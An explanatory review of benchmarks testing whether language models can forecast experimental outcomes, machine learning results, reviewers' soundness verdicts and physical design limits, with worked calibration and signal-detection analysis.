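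Answers to the open-ended questions suggest that models can describe approaches that sound workable without anticipating the one that succeeds. Of the six models, GPT-5.4 scored highest for similarity to the approach that worked, at only 3.3 out of 10, while the models' average feasibility scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.0. However, a model graded the proposals, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with those of human graders. On the date questions, all six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, with median errors of 4 to 26 months.

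### Problems with the yes-or-no questions

The yes-or-no results look like strong evidence that models can't judge whether an idea will work, but the questions have two serious problems.

An altered finding is not necessarily false. In one example, a real study found that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effect of the oxide surface beneath certain catalysts. The altered question is whether a method will show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The answer key lists "no" because the abstract does not mention that size, although nobody had tested the altered claim and found it wrong. When GPT-5.4 searched the web and answered "yes", Wu and colleagues counted this as a failure to notice the added condition. This scoring is fair for a test of careful reading, but it reveals little about how well a model forecasts experiments.

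A search experiment suggests that such cases matter. On a sample of 500 events, GPT-5.4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose to 96% with unrestricted web search, which could find the published results. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions reached only 60%, and the four models tested ranged from 58% to 78%. Since models often disagreed with the answer key even when they could look up the results, their low accuracy without search can't be due to poor forecasting alone.

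The knowledge cutoffs lead to a similar conclusion. Most of the yes-or-no questions concern events from before GPT-5.4's cutoff, so it could have read about them in training. It answered 50% of those correctly and 49% of the later ones. On multiple-choice questions, it scored about 4 points higher on events from before the cutoff. Leakage through training data apparently had little effect in this test, but only because the model remembered so little of what it might have read.

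The other problem is that the base rate of real findings is much higher in the test than outside it. They make up 43% of the yes-or-no questions, but very few of the detailed claims someone could write down will appear in a journal by a given month. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the real finding about morphine partly on the grounds that such a novel and narrow claim was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning is sensible for a claim from an unknown source, but it fails in CUSP because the questions start from discoveries that happened.

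People seem able to do better. Wu and colleagues gave human participants and GPT-4o the same background evidence on 100 advances in artificial intelligence. The participants answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions and 67% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5% and 40% correctly. But the participants answered after many of the events had taken place. The researchers told them to skip any event they recognised, but some may still have partly remembered the news. GPT-4o was also the oldest of OpenAI's models in the study.

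### Why the conclusions about confidence differ

BrainBench suggests that a model's confidence is a useful guide to whether it is right, SciPredict suggests that it is nearly useless, and CUSP suggests that it depends on the question. One reason they differ is that "confidence" means something different in each test. In BrainBench it is a continuous quantity calculated from the model's token probabilities. In SciPredict it is a rating the model writes down, and many models wrote 4 or 5 most of the time, which leaves little room to separate good answers from bad. Researchers could test how much this matters by asking models to state their confidence on BrainBench pairs and by calculating the perplexity of the answer options in SciPredict.

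The tasks also differ. CUSP provides the cleanest comparison, because the same models stated confidence in the same way on different kinds of question about the same events. The two strongest models were well calibrated when choosing among written approaches but badly overconfident when judging a single claim. Offering a choice of options does not by itself ensure good performance, though, since SciPredict's multiple-choice questions were hard for every model. Experts made each wrong option in SciPredict a plausible outcome of the same experiment. In CUSP, the right option described a method that worked, and GPT-4o invented the others. A strong model may be better at spotting invented methods than invented results.

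The choice of source studies also affects how well calibrated forecasters appear. *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* favour surprising findings, which a good forecaster would have thought unlikely, so questions from these journals make forecasters look overconfident when they predict the usual outcome. BrainBench's GPT-4 pairs came from a specialist journal, where more results probably follow familiar patterns. Bradley Love, the senior author of BrainBench, suggested as much when he told Neuroscience News that the models' success implies that much of science is not truly novel.

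Overconfidence is not universal even in predictions of experiments, since the probabilities that Igoe and colleagues collected were too low on average.

All three tests draw their questions from published results, so they don't measure how often a model would be right about an engineer's next prototype. A model could be perfectly calibrated on SciPredict and still overestimate the chance that a new modulator will work at all.

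## Predicting which machine learning idea or program will perform better

Machine learning has more measured results to check predictions against than most technical fields. A researcher can test a new training method on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and often get a score the same day, while a new turbine has to be built before anyone can measure it. Papers and public leaderboards already contain thousands of such scores.

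Although these tests are comparatively cheap, they can still take a lot of time and money. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training one network with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 chip, and that testing 25,600 proposals this way would cost over $16 million. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out research ideas. Accurate predictions would save much of this time and money, and some agents, such as ForeAgent, already use predictions to choose which programs to run.

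### Pairs of ideas from conference papers

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that retested optimizers) builds its questions from ideas and results in papers at leading AI conferences. Each question gives a research goal and describes two methods without their results, and the model must choose the method that won on more of the benchmarks. Both methods come from the same paper, so their tests are more likely to be comparable. The June 2025 version used 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair had at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

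Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the order of the ideas swapped. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Under this rule, tossing a coin for each order scores 25%, and always choosing the first idea listed scores 0%. Picking one idea at random and choosing it both times scores 50%.

GPT-4.1 scored 52% with a tool that found and summarized earlier papers. Fine-tuning it on the 6,000 pairs raised its score to 77%. The paper describes the models that weren't fine-tuned as no better than random guessing, but this is true only if they almost never changed their answers when the order of the two ideas changed.

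The search tool helped only when it summarized whole papers. On 600 of the test pairs, these summaries raised untrained GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42% to 53%, while abstracts alone lowered it to 39% and biased the model towards older ideas.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing, who judged 45 of the pairs in groups of five. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%) and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64%). Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight gives 27 (60%). The system faced a stricter test, because it had to be right with the ideas in both orders while the experts answered only once, but it had also trained on thousands of graded examples. With only 45 pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the majority vote.

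### The fall on unpublished ideas

Wen and colleagues then tested the system on unpublished ideas. Language processing experts had written about half of them and a language model the rest, and other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Removing ties left 33 pairs, each containing a new idea and the baseline it was meant to beat. The system picked the better performer in 21 of them (63.6%).

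This apparently large fall from 77% could be partly or wholly due to chance. A system with a true accuracy of 77% would get 21 or fewer right about 6% of the time, and a guesser who never changed an answer would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time.

If the fall is real, the ideas' subject matter may explain it. All the unpublished ideas were ways of prompting language models, and the system had also scored 64% on the 45 pairs of published ideas about language processing.

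Selective publication is another possible cause, since the method proposed in a conference paper usually beats the baseline. A model could learn to recognize the proposed method, perhaps from a more elaborate description, and score well without judging whether the method works. This shortcut would be less useful for unpublished ideas, more of which presumably failed. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the system's accuracy on new ideas that beat their baselines with its accuracy on those that did not.

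### Smaller models trained on leaderboards

Mule and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on 10,619 of their leaderboard pairs and tested them on 869 others. The simplest method trained Qwen3-8B to output only a label for the better idea. Other versions used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its reasoning and an answer. It gained 3 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, with smaller rewards for using the correct format.

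The label-only version scored 77%, compared with 69% to 73% for the versions trained by reinforcement learning. One of the reinforcement learning versions stopped writing reasoning partway through training and still received about the same reward.

The researchers used the same strict scoring as Wen and colleagues and also reported how often each model's answers stayed the same when the order changed. Readers can use these figures to calculate ordinary accuracy, which gives half credit when the answer changes, because the model is then right in one order and wrong in the other.

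| Model | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Answer changes with order | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20% | 9% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 61% | 28% | 11% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, label-only training | 77% | 17% | 6% | 80% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's strict score by 57 points but its ordinary accuracy by only 24. More than half of the gain in the strict score therefore came from making the model's answers less dependent on the order of the options. An engineer comparing two designs with an untrained model should ask in both orders, since a changed answer shows that the model does not consistently favor either design.

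The small model's lead over GPT-5 largely disappeared on unfamiliar subjects. On 705 pairs from leaderboards in fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis, the label-only version and GPT-5 both scored 46%, and the best trained version scored 49%. On the test set from Wen and colleagues, the best version scored 67%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current frontier models might do better.

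### One pair in detail

In one example that Mule and colleagues print, the goal is to train a network on small photographs that people labelled, sometimes wrongly, so that it classifies new photographs correctly.

Idea A trains two networks together. Each network picks out the photographs on which its own error is smallest, since these are the most likely to have correct labels, and the other network learns from them. The share of photographs that each network keeps is:

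share kept = 1 − τ × min(T / Tₖ, 1)

Here T is the number of passes through the data so far, and τ is related to the estimated share of wrong labels. If τ is 0.2 and Tₖ is 10, the networks keep 90% of the photographs at the fifth pass and 80% from the tenth pass on.

Idea B trains one network on all the photographs and corrects for mislabelling, using a table of how often people mistake each class for another. Suppose people label 20% of cats as dogs and 10% of dogs as cats. If the network is 90% sure that a photograph shows a cat, the chance that its label is "cat" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. Training compares this corrected figure with the actual label.

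A version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning argued for idea A, which discards some photographs, over idea B, which uses them all. The paper presents this answer as correct. (The paper codes its labels in opposite ways in different places, but its description of this example makes sense only if A won.) However, the model's argument misdescribed both ideas, stating that A learns from all the data throughout training and that B learns only from clean data.

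A better argument for A was that idea B needs an accurate table of mistakes and assumes that mistakes depend only on the true class, whereas people probably mislabel blurry or unusual photographs more often. An engineer who read the model's explanation would have learned the correct choice but been given a misleading reason for it.

### Probabilities behind the choices

Most results on paired ideas concern ranking alone. Wen and colleagues scored only choices, as did Mule and colleagues for GPT-5. But for their small models, Mule and colleagues also calculated calibration from the models' internal probabilities, after averaging over the two orders:

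p(A) = (probability of A when A is first + probability of A when B is first) / 2

Suppose a model gives the first idea a 90% chance of performing better when A comes first and a 70% chance when B comes first. Its probabilities for A are 90% and 30%, which average 60%. Strict scoring would count this pair as wrong because the model chose the first idea both times, but the average still slightly favors A.

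| Version of Qwen3-8B | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Largest error in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.094 | 0.283 |
| Label-only training | 0.168 | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.176 | 0.158 | 0.548 |

The untrained model's Brier score is about 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Label-only training cut the score by a third, and the paper describes this version as the best calibrated, but its expected calibration error was higher than before training. A model whose probabilities all stay near 50% can have only a small calibration error on such pairs. The Brier score improved after training because a large gain in discrimination outweighed the poorer calibration.

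### Cues other than merit

An idea's age predicts its success on leaderboards surprisingly well. In the test pairs from Mule and colleagues, the newer idea won 55% of the time and the older one 21%, and in the other 23% both ideas came from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and guessing at random when the years match, would score about 67%, higher than GPT-5's 61%. The descriptions omitted dates, but a model can probably guess an idea's age from its techniques.

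The label-only version was right on 85% of the pairs that the newer idea won and 70% of those that the older idea won, so it must have used more than recency. Mule and colleagues argue that recency is a legitimate clue because newer methods tend to perform better. But recency would not help an engineer choose between two designs that her colleagues proposed this week, so the most relevant figure for her is the model's 65% accuracy on pairs from the same year.

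Description length affected the accuracy of some versions. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone was right on 79% of pairs when the winning idea had the longer description and 66% when it had the shorter one. The label-only version showed no clear preference for longer descriptions. Rewording the winning ideas had no clear effect on any version.

Wen and colleagues tested many more cues of this kind. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference to their system. They also had a language model suggest cues, such as whether an idea was more specialized or more mathematical, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a cue pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. Such cues, or real qualities that go with them, therefore had some influence on the system but cannot explain most of its success.

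These checks do not remove the effects of selective publication, so choosing between two published ideas may be quite different from choosing between two first drafts.

### Predicting the size of a change

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) avoids this selection by using new experiments, and it requires more from the models than a choice between options. The experiments started with working programs for eight past competitions on the website Kaggle, whose tasks included predicting taxi fares, identifying dog breeds and detecting toxic comments. Each program scored near the middle of its competition's public leaderboard.

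GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed changes to the programs and carried them out, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. In half the cases, the researchers asked for a change that would look reasonable but make the score worse, so that the set would include many failures. Five models were given the task, the program and its score, the idea and the exact code change, and predicted the new score. The researchers analysed 269 of the 288 ideas, leaving out those with failed runs or missing predictions.

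To combine the tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change by σ, the standard deviation of all the changes on that task. For each model, they then fitted a line to the predicted changes plotted against the actual changes. R² is 1 if all the points lie on the line and 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the results. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope of predicted against actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
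|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five models did better than always predicting a decline, which would be right at most 57% of the time because about 43% of the ideas improved the score. That baseline depends on including ideas that were meant to fail. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 88% of its attempts to improve a score, so always predicting success for those attempts would be right more often than Opus 5.5 was overall (82%). For Kimi K3's attempts, the same rule would be right only 52% of the time.

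Predictions this accurate are useful for choosing which ideas to run. Under a simple bell-curve model, the idea a forecaster ranks highest has, on average, √R² of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49, so its top-ranked idea would have on average 70% of that advantage.

Because every slope is below 1, Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. This does not mean that the predictions are too cautious. Large changes are often partly luck, so even an ideal forecaster would underestimate them. If each prediction equalled the average result for ideas that looked the same to the forecaster, the slope would equal R², but all five slopes are higher. The line can also be reversed to show how much actual change goes with each unit of predicted change:

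actual change per unit of predicted change = R² / slope

For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80. Each extra 1σ of predicted improvement therefore corresponded to only about 0.8σ of actual improvement, so a user should make the predictions less extreme.

Individual predictions could be very wrong. GPT-6 Astra proposed making one part of the dog breed program favour simpler patterns ten times as strongly, expecting this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.39 on the dog breed task, compared with 0.94 on toxic comments. The competitions are old and public, so the models may have read about which changes worked.

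More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 and helped Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. All three did worse without the code change. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. The researchers ran each idea only once, so part of the remaining error is probably random variation that no forecaster could predict.

The models gave no probabilities or ranges, so this study cannot measure their calibration. An engineer deciding whether to risk a change could not tell from a prediction of +0.2σ whether the model was almost sure of a small improvement or considered a large improvement and a large decline almost equally likely.

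### New settings and physical designs

The same change can help one program and harm another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 real runs from nine settings for training or running language models. One proposed change was a variant of an optimizer called Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple method based on the most similar past runs predicted that the variant would reduce the error measure by 0.018. But this program already used Muon, and the variant increased the error by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, which was given no past results, predicted an increase of 0.035.

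Language models ranked changes much more accurately when shown past results. In five settings, showing Opus 5 the results of earlier runs in the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In a separate comparison of 13 models in one setting, the worst model with past results (0.64) did slightly better than the best model without them (0.62). Results from other settings helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five training settings.

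Engineers rarely have hundreds of earlier tests, but a few dozen may be enough to help. In one setting where a model was learning to write code, 34 earlier results raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. A pump manufacturer might have that many test reports, including some on failed prototypes, and could check whether they improve a model's predictions for its next designs.

Physical tests are harder to compare than machine learning experiments. In a separate experiment by Bansal and colleagues, two models implemented the same 66 ideas, and the results differed by less than 0.25σ for 58 of them. Two workshops building a pump from the same drawing would probably get less similar results, because castings, seals and assembly vary. The water and the operating load may also change between the test and normal use. A model trained on benchmark scores has had little chance to learn about these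 sources of uncertainty. Physical tests also take longer, so prediction errors would take longer to discover.

Another problem arises when a model's predictions guide the search for designs. An engineer who generates 1,000 pump designs and builds the one with the highest predicted output is likely to pick one that the model has overestimated. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained one model to propose changes that a second model rated highly. When the second model received no new test results, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Regularly testing some of the highest-rated proposals and giving the second model the results largely preserved the quality of its rankings, but each round of testing could take months for pumps.

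## Judging research proposals against reviewers' verdicts

Experts can check whether a plan could answer its question before anyone runs the experiment. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a ceramic coating reduces wear on turbine blades. Her plan is sound if she runs coated and uncoated blades side by side in the same river, but not if she runs the coated blades in a clear stream and the uncoated ones in a sandy river. Both judgments hold whether or not the coating works, so a model that approves the first plan has made no forecast about the coating.

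Some tests of language models score answers against expert reviewers' verdicts on plans. This is much cheaper than running the experiments, but it measures agreement with reviewers, whose verdicts may be a poor guide to what happens when someone carries out the plan.

### How SoundnessBench works

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. ICLR reviewers give each paper a soundness score from 1 to 4, separate from their overall rating. The researchers built the test in four steps:

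1. They collected 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 and kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores.
2. They labelled a paper sound if its average score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the papers in between.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and the planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results.
4. Other models split each extract into separate claims and checked them against the paper. About two-thirds of the extracts passed, with support for at least 70% of their claims.

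The final set has 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals, so the base rate of soundness is 58%. It contains about 3% of the original submissions and leaves out the middling papers, which are probably the hardest to judge.

One unsound proposal describes FreeLM, a small language model meant to handle many tasks without fine-tuning for each one. The plan compares it with GPT-3 on a standard set of language tasks. But FreeLM's training includes examples from those tasks, so a higher score would not show that it performs better on new ones.

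Twelve models read each hypothesis and its experiments, wrote a justification and chose "high" or "low". The standard prompt described the two labels. The strict prompt included instructions to choose "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous, and to prefer "low" if information was missing.

| Model | Standard prompt: unsound / sound proposals approved | Strict prompt: unsound / sound proposals approved |
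|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 75% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% / 97% | 28% / 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% / 95% | 6% / 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% / 98% | 24% / 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% / 99% | 61% / 76% |
| Average of all 12 | 74% / 92% | 20% / 36% |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of unsound proposals on average. At the average approval rates for sound and unsound proposals, about 63% of the approved proposals would be sound, barely more than the 58% in the whole set. Rejections could be more informative, since Claude Opus 4.6 rejected few proposals, but 88% of those were unsound.

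The strict prompt cut the false approval rate to 19.9%, but the models recognised only 36% of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at rejecting unsound proposals under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict one.

### A movable threshold

Ho and colleagues describe the results under the standard prompt as an optimism bias. The models leaned towards approval, but this doesn't show that their probabilities were too high. A model that gave every proposal the base rate, 58%, would be perfectly calibrated, but its false approval rate would be 100% with an approval threshold of 50% and 0% with a threshold of 60%.

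Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates the threshold from discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is:

d′ = z(share of sound proposals approved) − z(share of unsound proposals approved)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model approves sound and unsound proposals equally often. The formula assumes that the model's internal scores for the two kinds of proposal follow bell curves of equal width.

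By this measure, GPT-5.4 under the standard prompt and Claude Opus 4.6 under the strict prompt judged proposals almost equally well, each with a d′ of about 1.0. Opus 4.6 had a d′ of about 1.3 under the standard prompt, so the strict prompt made it no better at telling good proposals from bad ones, although its errors became more evenly divided between false approvals and false rejections.

Other studies have found that prompts mostly move the threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes designed to bias models' judgments reliably shifted the threshold in all 14 comparisons but changed d′ in only three. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that a longer, more detailed prompt lowered grading models' leniency from 81% to 52%, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that expected calibration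 error also mixes the threshold and d′, so it can't show which has changed.

GPT-5.4 may have rejected every proposal simply because the strict prompt told models to prefer "low" when something was missing. A short extract from a paper nearly always leaves something out. The prompts also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, but Ho and colleagues scored only the labels.

Opus 4.6 approved 197 more sound proposals and 202 more unsound ones with the standard prompt than with the strict one. The standard prompt is therefore better if running a sound project gains at least slightly more than running an unsound one loses. The strict prompt could be better for a laboratory with little money and many proposals.

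How likely an approval is to be correct also depends on the base rate of sound proposals. Under the standard prompt, 75% of the proposals GPT-5.4 approved in the test were sound. If only 20% of the plans in a laboratory's queue were sound, and the model approved sound and unsound plans at the same rates as in the test, 35% of its approvals would be correct.

### Flaws the models noticed and missed

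The models can recognise a severe flaw. Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer tested the hypotheses. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

Natural flaws are subtler, and models sometimes pointed them out but approved the plan anyway. GPT-5.4 questioned the fairness of FreeLM's comparisons but judged the proposal closer to "high" than "low". Another proposal was for a speech system that would need less computation, but the measures it listed covered only output quality. GPT-5.4 pointed out this omission and still approved the proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover the missing measurements implicitly. An engineer who reads only the verdict can therefore miss weaknesses that the model listed.

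Searching the literature did not clearly help. ScholarEval, a system that looks up earlier work on each proposed method, scores the method's soundness from 0 to 10. The researchers compared it with direct prompting on 350 proposals:

| Method | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarEval, cut-off of 7 | 97% | 99% | 0.5 |
| ScholarEval, cut-off of 8 | 66% | 73% | 0.2 |
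| Standard prompt | 93% | 98% | 0.6 |
| Strict prompt | 10% | 26% | 0.7 |

Ho and colleagues call the cut-off of 8 a modest improvement because it balances the two kinds of error better. But the d′ values, calculated here from their approval rates, are no evidence that the retrieved papers made the system better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

A rule based only on a proposal's length did about as well as the average model. It correctly judged 59% of the unsound proposals and 63% of the sound ones, an average of 61%. The models averaged 59% under the standard prompt and 58% under the strict one. The rule had a small advantage because the researchers set its cut-off using the same proposals it was tested on.

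Memorized papers probably don't explain the high approval rates. Models whose training ended before the 2026 submissions approved 77% of the unsound proposals from that year, slightly more than the 74% they approved in the full set. Masking the names of methods changed the results by about one point. Chat training had little effect on one Qwen model, which approved about 81% of the unsound proposals both before and after it.

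### Reviewers who had seen the results

The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, including results that the models could not see, and those results could have influenced their soundness scores. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals read one of two versions of a trial. The methods sections were identical, but one version reported a benefit and the other no difference. Reviewers gave the methods higher scores in the positive version and found more errors in the no-difference version. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues found in *The Null Result Penalty* (2024) that economists also rate a study as lower in quality when it finds no effect, even if the sample size and precision are the same.

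If ICLR reviewers have the same bias, some SoundnessBench labels partly reflect whether the idea worked. A model that judged every plan perfectly would then disagree with some of the labels.

Ho and colleagues therefore had experts judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the full papers. Replacing the original labels with these judgments barely changed the average false approval rate on those proposals under the standard prompt, which went from 65.3% to 64.8%. Both rates are below the 74.0% for the whole set, apparently because these proposals were easier for the models to reject.

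The published scores also make it possible to work out how often the two sets of labels agreed:

| | Experts judged the plan sound | Experts judged the plan unsound |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviewers judged the paper sound | 69 | 50 |
| ICLR reviewers judged the paper unsound | 17 | 191 |

The labels match for 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. In most of the disagreements, the experts rejected a plan from a paper that reviewers considered sound, and they rejected 42% of such plans overall. Good results may have made the reviewers more lenient, or the extracts may have left out details that would have reassured the experts.

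Doubtful labels cannot explain most of the false approvals, because the models approved an average of 63% of the 191 proposals that both groups considered unsound. The labels of the sound proposals are less certain, so some of the strict prompt's false rejections could be correct, but the models approved only 33% of the 69 proposals that both groups considered sound.

### How much reviewers disagree

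SoundnessBench kept only papers on which reviewers agreed, but such agreement is not typical. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviews of the same papers. Only 34% of the pairs had the same overall score, and 20% differed by at least 4 points on a scale that goes up to 10.

Whole committees disagree too. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two independent committees judged the same 882 papers. They reached different decisions on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

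Authors also predict these verdicts badly. In a survey at the same conference, their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, but the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. The same randomness would limit a model forecasting reviewers' decisions on ordinary papers, so a calibrated model would rarely be very confident.

Agreement is lower still when reviewers see only an idea. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both placed it among the better or the worse ideas. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66% for NeurIPS 2021 and 72% for a set of ICLR 2024 papers. Reviewers' overall ratings of the ideas had a correlation of 0.85 with their ratings for excitement, but only 0.10 with their ratings for feasibility.

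### Ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, a follow-up by the same team, tested whether such ratings predict what happens when researchers carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each about ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of these, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers could adjust details such as datasets but not the proposed method. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers rated the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

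| Rating from 1 to 10 | Human ideas: before / after | Model-written ideas: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 / 4.9 | 5.8 / 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 / 4.5 | 5.7 / 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 / 4.8 | 6.0 / 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 / 4.0 | 5.4 / 3.4 |

Of these ratings, effectiveness comes closest to measuring whether a design works. Reviewers forecast it before the ideas were executed and based it on the measured results afterwards, with 6 meaning noticeable improvements in some tests, 5 meaning mixed results, and 3 meaning mostly no better than existing methods. On average, their forecasts were right for human ideas but 1.9 points too high for model-written ideas. A language model that matched these reviewers perfectly would have made the same error.

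The model-written ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four ratings, but ended up lower on all four. Their scores fell by significantly more, in the statistical sense, but the final gap is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study does not establish that the human ideas were better.

Even where the forecasts were right on average, they were little help in identifying the better ideas. The correlation between effectiveness ratings before and after execution was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for model-written ones. With so few ideas, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly −0.44 to 0.47 and −0.25 to 0.54), so a moderate relationship is still possible. Noise in the ratings also limits how strong the correlation could be. At NeurIPS, the average scores of two committees judging the same finished papers correlated at only 0.59.

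These reviewers rated how promising an idea was, whereas SoundnessBench's labels record whether a plan can test its hypothesis. A more direct test would follow sound and unsound plans through to their results, but soundness alone would probably still predict success only weakly, because a sound plan can test a bad idea.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before execution, some rated an idea on the assumption that its experiments would succeed, and one wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, nearly all reviewers considered the measured performance, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Changes to the plans explain little of the gap. Studies with human judges proposed in six model-written ideas were dropped because they were too slow or expensive, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

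Some of the problems were visible in the plans. One model-written idea relied on a dataset that does not exist, which a careful check would have caught. A reviewer could hardly have foreseen the problem with another model-written idea, an elaborate method for making a chatbot more empathetic. In experiments, it showed no marked improvement over a basic prompt asking for empathy.

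## Rejecting designs that physics rules out

Calculations can show that some designs are impossible. A steel beam collapses above a certain load and a turbine disk bursts above a certain speed, and engineers can calculate both limits from the shape and strength of the part. A test based on such limits has an exact answer key that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. The researcher can also choose how far each design is from its limit. A model that approves a load 0.01% too high may only have rounded a number, but rounding can't explain approving a load 30% too high.

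Yang and Wang tested 12 models this way in October 2026, with 4,860 separate requests. They describe each problem by its margin:

m = d/c − 1

Here d is the load or speed in the problem and c is the calculated limit. A design is possible at a margin of −3% and impossible at +3%.

### Calculating the limits

Each beam rests on three supports and carries a load on each of its two spans. When the bending moment at some point reaches the plastic moment, Mₚ, the steel there yields and the beam turns at that point like a stiff hinge. Once enough hinges have formed, a span folds and the beam collapses.

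In one problem, a load P of 250 kilonewtons, about the weight of 25 tonnes, sits at distance a from an outer support and distance b from the middle one. The span folds when hinges form under the load and at the middle support. If the load then sinks by a small distance δ, the work it does equals the work that the hinges absorb:

λPδ = Mₚ(δ/a + δ/b) + Mₚ(δ/b)

The load factor, λ, is the number that multiplies the load. Solving for it gives the limit:

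c = Mₚ(1/a + 2/b) / P ≈ 425.3 / 250 ≈ 1.701

The load factor in the problem is 2.211, which means a load of 553 kilonewtons. This factor is 30% higher than 1.701 (2.211 / 1.701 − 1), so the beam would collapse well before it carried this load.

A disk reaches its limit when all of its metal yields. With a and b now standing for the radius of the central hole and of the rim, the burst speed ω is given by:

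ω² = Y(1 − a/b) / [ρ(b² − a³/b)/3 + σ/ω₀²]

Y is the stress at which the metal yields, ρ is its density, and σ is the pull of the blades on the rim at the normal speed ω₀. For one steel disk, the formula gives 20,881 revolutions per minute. The problem describes a test at 21,090, which is 1.0% faster. The forces grow with the square of the speed, so they are about 2% higher in the test.

Yang and Wang calculated every limit with two programs that use different algorithms. For the beams, the first program searches for ways the beam could fold, each of which gives an upper limit on the load it can carry. The second searches for sets of internal forces that balance the load without exceeding the steel's strength, each of which gives a load the beam can carry. For each of 132 beams, the lowest load from the first program and the highest from the second differed by at most 4 parts in 10¹⁵.

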